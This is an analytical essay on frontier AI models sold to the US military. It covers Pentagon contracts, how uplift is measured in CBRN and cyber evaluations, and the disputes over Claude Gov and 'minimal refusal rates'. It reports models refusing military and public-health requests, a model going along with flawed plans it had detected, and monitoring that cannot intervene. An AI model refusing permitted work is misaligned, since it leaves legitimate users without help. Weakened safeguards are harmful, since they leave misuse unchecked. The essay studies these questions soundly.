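# Military capability in AI models as a product feature and as an assessed hazard

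## What defense customers buy and what safety assessments rate

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long computer tasks without a person guiding each step. The companies that build them sell access to businesses and the public, and several also supply armed forces and intelligence agencies. Defense customers want help planning operations, identifying targets, analysing intelligence and defending or attacking computer networks.

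The same companies test their models for skills that could help someone cause mass harm. They look for uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful or military task compared with working without it. Some skills appear in both the sales and the tests because they are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military ends, or both protection and attack. Finding software flaws is the clearest example, since it takes much the same work whether the goal is to fix a flaw or to use it to break in.

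### What the Pentagon has bought

The current arrangement began in July 2025, when the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), so the four could cost up to $800 million under the original terms, though the companies may have received much less. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps rather than answering one question. Its head at the time, Doug Matty, spoke of using them in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

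The contract papers give detail that the public announcements left out. A news outlet obtained more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The planned applications included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. In wording shared by all four contracts, the Pentagon said it hoped to refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

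Besides buying software under these contracts, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets built from its own use cases, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their next models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the forecasting. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that the public would do better to rely on independent assessment. Her objection also applies to many of the safety tests on which developers base their releases, since developers run and interpret those tests themselves.

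The contracts expanded over time. An amendment with OpenAI dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that direct operations. In two other documents, the Pentagon asked for OpenAI's model to refuse less often, though both parties say these were drafts that officials released by mistake.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced a second, broader set of agreements, this time for its classified networks. The eight companies are SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts list seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first press release (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic is not among them, having refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

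The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Officials expect the models to help personnel combine data, understand situations and make decisions in "complex operational environments". The companies will install their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 of the Pentagon's scale for computer networks. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

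Not all eight companies supply a frontier model. According to TechSpot, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computing infrastructure that models run on, NVIDIA mainly contributes its open Nemotron models, and Reflection had not yet released a model.

Very little about the terms is public. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the full contract language and asked whether the military uses AI at any stage of target selection. Warren (2026) based her suspicion partly on a remark by Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, that the tools would bring "absolute decision superiority". That phrase is too vague to be strong evidence. A *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026, cited by The Intercept, is better evidence, though it is press reporting about one campaign. It said that US Central Command used Anthropic's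 models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The contract passages that The Intercept quotes do not mention targeting, although Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher it interviewed, interprets the terms as covering it.

Most of the military's everyday AI use takes place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform for service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three run at Impact Level 5, which is for sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms.

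Officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users by May 2026. On September 22, its deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that up to 2 million people used it each week, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. A weekly count cannot exceed the total number of people who have ever used the platform, so either the officials were measuring different things or one of them was wrong. Mazol's figure is the more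 cautious one to use. Both men said there were about 80,000 users before the platform, so use has clearly grown.

Mazol also said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. If it does, the gap between office help and operational help will narrow, at least in software.

These numbers don't measure how well the models do the work. Warren pointed out that when the Pentagon announced the May agreements, the only evidence of success it offered was the number of users, prompts and agents. She asked what testing it does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on a given task. The test datasets mentioned in the 2025 contracts suggest that some such testing exists, but no results are public.

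### What the developers rate

Much more has been written on the safety side. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy naming the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold back the model. The developer sets this level in advance so that commercial pressure has less influence at release.

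Safeguards limit misuse of a model's capabilities without removing them. They include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who the user is. A developer can therefore offer a trusted customer a version with fewer safeguards, which matters a great deal for defense sales.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detail on how a company chooses which capabilities to track. It lists three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be listed, an area must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable by tests, be something existing tools could not cause in the same way, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

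Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model outside the company. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and undertakes to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

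In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence and rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating (*Path to Astra*). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite of the framework was under way.

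OpenAI keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference; and loss of control over a model. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

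The other two large suppliers to the 2025 program with well-known frameworks are Anthropic and Google. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also set thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

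Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks lists conventional military planning or targeting as a risk category. The 50-death threshold does not by itself rule out conventional strikes, since a single one can exceed it. The Intercept reports that one American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. The evidence about other developers is less direct. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks tend to keep to predefined categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber offense, and that most developers score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. These findings describe twelve frameworks as a group, so one of them could still include conventional military uses.

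A framework is also only a partial guide to what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field, but their more specific criticism holds regardless of the scores. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

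### Where the two lists meet

The table sets four skills that defense customers use or buy beside the categories in OpenAI's frameworks.

| Skill | On the customer's side | In OpenAI's frameworks | Both filled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Vincent: planning and logistics documents on GenAI.mil | No category | No |
| Targeting | The Intercept: press report of "target identification" in the Iran war | No category | No |
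| Intelligence | The Intercept: intelligence analysis, in all four 2025 contracts | No category | No |
| Cyber | The Intercept: cybersecurity, in all four 2025 contracts | OpenAI: tracked category with High and Critical thresholds | **Yes** |

Cyber is the only capability that appears both in what defense customers buy and in what safety assessments rate, and the two can describe it in similar terms. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an AI agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. A Pentagon task force built the agent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The officer in charge presented the result as a success but named neither the model nor the task, which may well have been routine defensive work. The time saved is far short of OpenAI's High threshold, but that threshold is about removing bottlenecks in cyber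 operations, which is also what pleased the Army.

Autonomy, which the table leaves out, is a partial match. The 2025 contracts mention autonomous systems, and OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction. But OpenAI is asking whether a model might act outside anyone's control, whereas a military buyer wants a system that acts on its own within orders. Every major framework rates biological and chemical weapons, but none of the contract language made public so far includes a request for help with them.

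A hazard rating is an assessor's finding about how much harm a capability could enable. It is made before the release decision, which determines who may use a model, in which version and under what conditions. Astra's Critical designation is a hazard rating, and it would have been the same if OpenAI had then supplied the model only to a few screened organizations, or to nobody. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back the release of a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

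A developer can call a skill dangerous and still sell it to an army without contradicting itself, as an explosives manufacturer can. But it then has to explain why this customer may have what others may not, based on the task, the purpose, or the identity of the user. It is an open question whether any of these gives a coherent line between help to allies and dangerous uplift, one that a developer could state in advance and apply to a new customer.

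## How an assessment measures uplift, and where the user's identity enters

Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of succeeding at a task, so an assessor cannot measure it by examining the model alone. Someone first has to choose a threat actor (the kind of person or group who might misuse the model) and a task. The assessor then estimates how often that actor would succeed without the model (the baseline) and with it, and compares the increase with the developer's threshold.

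Each of these choices can change the result. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) say that earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differed too much in their actors, baselines and scoring to be compared. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, therefore fixed their own choices in advance. Their threat actor had a little relevant education, which in chemistry meant at least one college-level course but no degree. Participants had to plan an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties on a budget of $7,500, except in the nuclear case, where they planned how to acquire and smuggle material with $75,000. The baseline was a search engine.

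527 participants wrote plans. One group had only the search engine, another had a pre-release model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one rating rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, in both new and revised plans.

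Only the radiological plans met that test. The experts also judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so good instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a much better plan. The developer retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the researchers report that the new version stayed below the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of success are the experts' guesses.

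Few developers set their thresholds this precisely. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their review below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm a company will accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" and include no measurable condition.

### Absolute uplift, relative uplift and expected harm

Let p₀ be the actor's chance of completing the task without the model and p₁ the chance with it. Then:

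- absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀
- relative uplift = p₁ / p₀
- expected extra harm = attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × severity

Attempts are the number of tries in a given period by people who have the model, and severity is the average harm when a try succeeds.

Suppose that a planning assistant helps both a trained military staff and an untrained group. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
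|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 0.60 | 0.75 | 15 points | 1.25 times |
| Untrained group | 0.02 | 0.10 | 8 points | 5 times |

The staff gain more in absolute terms and the group gains more in relative terms, so an assessor who reports only one measure partly determines who looks dangerous. A ratio limits how much improvement skilled people can show. Someone who already succeeds 60% of the time cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.67, even with a perfect assistant. If a developer set its threshold at a doubling of success, it could never find uplift for the trained staff.

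A threshold in percentage points has the opposite bias. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as a relative increase, but their rule is about a difference in scores. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a tenth of the range is 10 points. The trained staff's 15 points would clear that bar and the untrained group's 8 points would not, although the group has become five times as likely to succeed. (Their study used other measures as well, and it excluded trained people, so this is a point about the rule and not a prediction of what they would have found.)

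The absolute increase is the right figure for estimating harm. Suppose that untrained groups make 50 hostile attempts a year, and that on average one succeeds without the model and five succeed if every group has it. The model then adds 4 successes, or 0.08 per attempt. If limits on access mean that only 5 of the 50 attempts use the model, it adds 5 × 0.08, or 0.4 successes. The other 45 attempts still take place and succeed at the old rate. The model adds fewer successes because the release decision limits access to it, while its capability is unchanged.

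The buyer's benefit is calculated the same way. If the trained staff draw up 1,000 plans a year, 150 more of them succeed with the assistant.

Intent is not an input to p₁. Two teams with the same training, equipment and time will do equally well with the same model, whichever government employs them. Intent enters the calculation through attempts and severity, because it determines whether a team attempts something hostile and how much damage it aims for. A determined attacker may succeed more often by working for longer, but an assessor can specify the time spent without knowing the motive. A released model may also refuse a user who reveals a bad purpose, so assessors often test a version without refusals to see what the model could do for anyone who got past the refusals.

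The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, which may understate the model's uplift, because more people may try a task if it becomes easier. In the invented example, suppose attempts rise from 50 to 80 because the model exists. The expected successes then rise from 1 to 8, so the model adds 7 instead of 4.

Uplift trials provide no data on attempted attacks, and the historical record is thin. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Someone used an agent in 23 of them, and none of those caused 100 or more casualties. Estimates of the expected harm from a biological mass-casualty attack therefore rely mostly on judgment.

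### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The trial measured p₀ and p₁ directly, but only for novices. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the methods involved. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

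Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no laboratory instruction. The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they serve as a proxy for reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task, participants were given only an objective, and had to work out the method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

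The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Absolute uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, and relative uplift was 0.79. The groups differed by one person, and the result is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Some secondary results favored the language-model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that the language-model group's success rate on a typical task of this kind would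 be about 1.4 times that of the others, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result does not prove that the models gave no help. The trial does make it unlikely that models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists within two months.

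The models helped so little because they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

Measured uplift depends heavily on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes another recent study, in which novices answered biosecurity questions with the help of models from the same three companies. They were about four times as accurate as novices with only internet search. The two studies tested similar people with similar models but found ratios of roughly 4 and 1.4. The main difference was that only the study with the lower ratio required hands-on work.

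Neither figure applies to experts or states. Hong's participants worked alone on separate tasks, in a laboratory built and stocked for them. A state program has specialists who can spot a wrong sequence, colleagues to share the work, and far more time than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more uplift in absolute terms because they can judge a model's answers and so make better use of it. The trial included no experts, so this remains a hypothesis. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because both models and users have progressed since 2025.

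### Thresholds written for novices and for well-resourced teams

Developers have to decide which actors their thresholds cover, and many are vague about this. Zhang collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve companies' frameworks as of April 2026. For CBRN weapons, Amazon refers to someone who is not a subject-matter expert, and Google DeepMind to actors with low to medium resources. OpenAI mentions both novices with a basic technical background and "an expert". Microsoft also includes people with doctorates in related fields. Magic, a small developer, is unusually specific about one cyber scenario, which involves a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor.

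Zhang proposes to describe every threat actor by six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the domain, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The scheme comes from a master's project, no developer is known to have adopted it, and an assessor could test only a few of its 12,500 possible combinations. Still, assessors who used it would have to state whose p₀ they are measuring. Otherwise, two studies may report uplift from different starting points and appear to disagree.

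The scheme describes what an actor can do but not who the actor is. This matters for defense sales because an allied state's biological defense laboratory and a hostile state's weapons laboratory could have identical profiles.

Anthropic has published separate thresholds for novices and skilled teams. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential.

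The higher threshold is about novel weapons and a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches this threshold if the team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

The lower threshold tests for uplift in the ordinary sense, a sufficiently large gap between p₁ and p₀. The higher threshold tests for substitution, which means that a team with the model but no specialist does as well as a team with the specialist but no model. In another invented case, a team succeeds 20% of the time alone, 50% with a specialist and 40% with the model. The model doubles the team's chance of success but does not meet the higher threshold, because the team does better with the specialist.

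Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, in the technical report on its Mythos 5 model. It treats Mythos 5 as having reached the novice threshold. It judged that the model does not reach the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. But it also concluded that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In September it judged the successor model, Mythos 5.1, the same way on both thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

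The evidence for Mythos 5 came from several small exercises. In one, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, used Mythos 5 to design defenses against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and two of the other three outscored every specialist pair. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

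Since everyone had the model, the exercise did not measure uplift. It does suggest substitution on this one task, because specialists without the model would presumably have done no better than specialists with it. But comparing three pairs with three others gives very weak evidence, and nobody tried out the written protocols they produced.

However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to go along with flawed plans even after detecting the flaws. In a trial of five three-person teams that planned biological attacks, every plan had critical gaps.

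The wording of the threshold mattered to the verdict. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". According to Zhang, it admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6. By April the text referred to moderately resourced, expert-backed teams, and in May Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic described this change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. The June finding that Mythos 5 probably improves expert teams' chances fits the older descriptions fairly well, but the model meets the new one only if it can do the specialist's job.

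### Is novice uplift the hazard and expert uplift the product?

A developer could reconcile its sales to defense customers with its hazard assessments by arguing that the danger lies in uplift to novices, who gain abilities they never had. Defense customers employ trained people, and the product only makes them faster.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving skilled people out of their study, and both would support this view. The first is that experts can already plan such attacks, so including them would confuse their existing ability with the model's contribution. This reason is weak, because a control group measures that existing ability, p₀, and the assessor subtracts it. The second is that most safety frameworks are about people whom a model would newly enable to cause harm. Anthropic took that approach with its smaller Sonnet 5 model when it judged the uplift to be limited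 for threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. The second reason fairly describes what many frameworks cover, but it does not show that help to experts is harmless.

In Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model. If that holds generally, what makes a model valuable to a competent military staff also makes it valuable to a competent enemy.

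The most obvious objection to the claim is that hostile states have experts too. In the invented example, a hostile state's planners would gain the same 15 points as the allied staff. If they made 5 attempts a year, the model would add 0.75 successes, fewer than the 4 it adds for the 50 untrained attempts. But the state would account for more of the expected harm if each of its successes did more than about five times as much damage as a success from an untrained attempt, and an uplift trial can't show whether that is the case.

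A defender of the claim could reply that states have more to lose than terrorists and are easier to deter, so they may make very few attempts. This is plausible for mass-casualty weapons, but much less so for espionage or cyber operations, which states carry out all the time.

The other reply is that a capable state would have good AI without buying it from an American company. Suppose that its planners succeed 60% of the time with no modern model, 72% with their own country's model and 75% with the American one. The American model adds 15 points compared with no modern model, but only 3 compared with the country's own. Anthropic's documents use different baselines. For its higher threshold, the example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so help from newer rivals does not reduce the rating. But in the announcement of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards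 for general release, Anthropic described uplift as help that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, which, read literally, would include a rival's model.

A 2023 baseline seems the better choice for a hazard rating. If the baseline included rivals' current models, each developer could cite the others, and every model's rating would fall even as all of them became more dangerous. What rivals already offer is relevant, however, to a decision about whether to sell to a particular customer.

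Keeping the model from hostile states is also harder than keeping it from amateurs. Anthropic believes a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). It does not think such states are currently making this a priority. In the formula, user vetting can bring the number of attempts amateurs make with the model close to zero, but the number for a state depends partly on the developer's security.

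The other half of the claim, that expert uplift is the product, is also weak. GenAI.mil is open to the Pentagon's whole workforce, and few of them are specialists in everything they use it for. A junior officer who can produce a decent logistics plan without calling a logistician has received novice uplift, and a defense customer would gladly pay for it.

"Novice" is a relative term. For one of its chemical weapons exercises, Anthropic recruited ten chemists with doctorates and called them non-experts, apparently because they did not specialize in weapons.

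The distinction between novices and experts is still useful for deciding where to put safeguards. There are many untrained people, and a developer with millions of users cannot know them all, so it makes sense to treat any user as a possible threat and block certain requests for nearly everyone. Skilled teams are fewer, but stopping them takes stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry follow this pattern, calling for precautions against opportunistic theft at the novice threshold and defenses that would hold against well-resourced attackers at the higher one.

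The distinction between experts and novices does not separate allies from adversaries, though, because both employ experts and both train novices. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this in its policy, which sets a further threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that affect the global balance of power. Weapons development is one of the fields listed, although for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. The main concern at this threshold is the best-staffed users. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible actors who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Actors who are bound by one need not treat each other as threats. A trial that measures p₀ and p₁ cannot determine whether a government or company belongs to such a regime, because that depends on its commitments.

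## Fewer refusals as a product requirement

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for US national security customers. Anthropic said one advantage of the models was that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also said they had undergone the same safety testing as all its other models.

Refusals that protect the public when a model's users are anonymous can be a fault in a product for vetted professionals. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks for a summary of an intercepted conversation in which two men plan a bombing. A model trained for the public may decline because the text is about violence, and the analyst then has to write the summary by hand.

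Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because two models can go through the same tests and still behave differently. Where assessors test a version without refusals, the hazard rating doesn't depend on how often the finished product refuses. But the announcement gives no refusal rates for either Claude Gov or ordinary Claude, so it's unclear how much they differ.

### How Claude Gov differs from the public product

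The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before the announcement. The most detailed public description of Claude Gov comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products from its supply chain after the company refused to give up two contractual limits on their use, and Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection in the commercial product and what remains of them in Claude Gov.

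| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Refuses less with classified material |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | The standard list of prohibited uses | Fewer prohibitions; allows analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example |

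The usage policy is only a contract. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means and cannot see what the military types. Training is therefore the only one of the three layers that can stop an individual request to Claude Gov, so a customer who wants fewer refusals is asking the developer to weaken that safeguard.

The same ruling describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the public, commercial model in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Those prompts may well have concerned infectious disease, since a public health agency has to ask about things that Anthropic would rather not explain to the general public. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

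The court also noted that the Pentagon can discover such problems before it uses a model in the field. Before the department approves a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers run their own evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its replies with those of other models and of people, which can reveal unwanted refusals.

The second court took a harsher view of refusals. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a different and broader statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). One reason it cited was that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favors the Pentagon, the refused requests involved threat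 assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its function. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating its design, whatever the motive. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority considered it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform national security work the department thought necessary. One of the three judges dissented.

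A trained refusal is a safeguard in a frontier safety framework, but under this ruling it can also help justify excluding a supplier as a security risk. The reasoning seems to apply to any developer that trains refusals into a model it sells to the government, because the majority considered what the supplier does to the product, not why. An agency would still have to determine that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A month earlier, the California court had set aside the parallel designation, which was made under a statute that requires an "adversary".

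### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

The Pentagon also asked another supplier, OpenAI, in writing for fewer refusals. The Intercept obtained contract papers that include a version of OpenAI's agreement labeled P00003, which expands the 2025 prototype deal. Under it, OpenAI would test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

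The definition contains no number and does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it probably means the model would have few or no safeguards. It could also mean, more narrowly, that the models would answer nearly everything within the chosen problem sets and still refuse other requests. The problem sets are unspecified, so either reading could be right. Contractual bans would still apply even if the models rarely refused. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes one such ban, OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons.

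Whether OpenAI agreed to the clause is in dispute. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts, without drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by both parties on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. When the outlet asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract.

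Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. No corrected version appears to have been public by early October 2026.

OpenAI says it never agreed to such language. By its account, the department proposed the wording in an earlier draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the department agreed to take it out. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This is a weaker denial than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if the parties had signed the clause and later replaced it.

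The contract OpenAI signed on February 27 for classified networks has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text under it is redacted in the released copy. The definition may be unchanged, or OpenAI may have had it changed or removed. The redaction is poor evidence either way, since many of the released documents are heavily redacted.

OpenAI's denial establishes that the department wanted this, because OpenAI says the department proposed the wording. It remains unclear whether OpenAI accepted it.

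### A benchmark of military refusals

EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military, has published figures on how often models refuse military work, which make the Pentagon's complaint easier to judge. In the company's paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on what they believe is the first benchmark of its kind.

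The main test set contains 221 queries. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote them without help from AI. Each query had to be realistic, of a fairly common type, and likely to provoke a refusal from current models.

To score the replies, a program first searches each one for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it finds one, a second language model, the judge, classifies the reply. In a refusal, the model declines for safety or policy reasons. In a deflection, it gives only generalities or changes the subject. A third category covers replies in which the model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The researchers count blank replies separately.

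When the judge was used alone, it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the sensitive content interfered with its classification. The phrase search prevents this, but a vague reply that contains none of the listed phrases never reaches the judge and counts as an answer. The benchmark may therefore overstate how often models answered.

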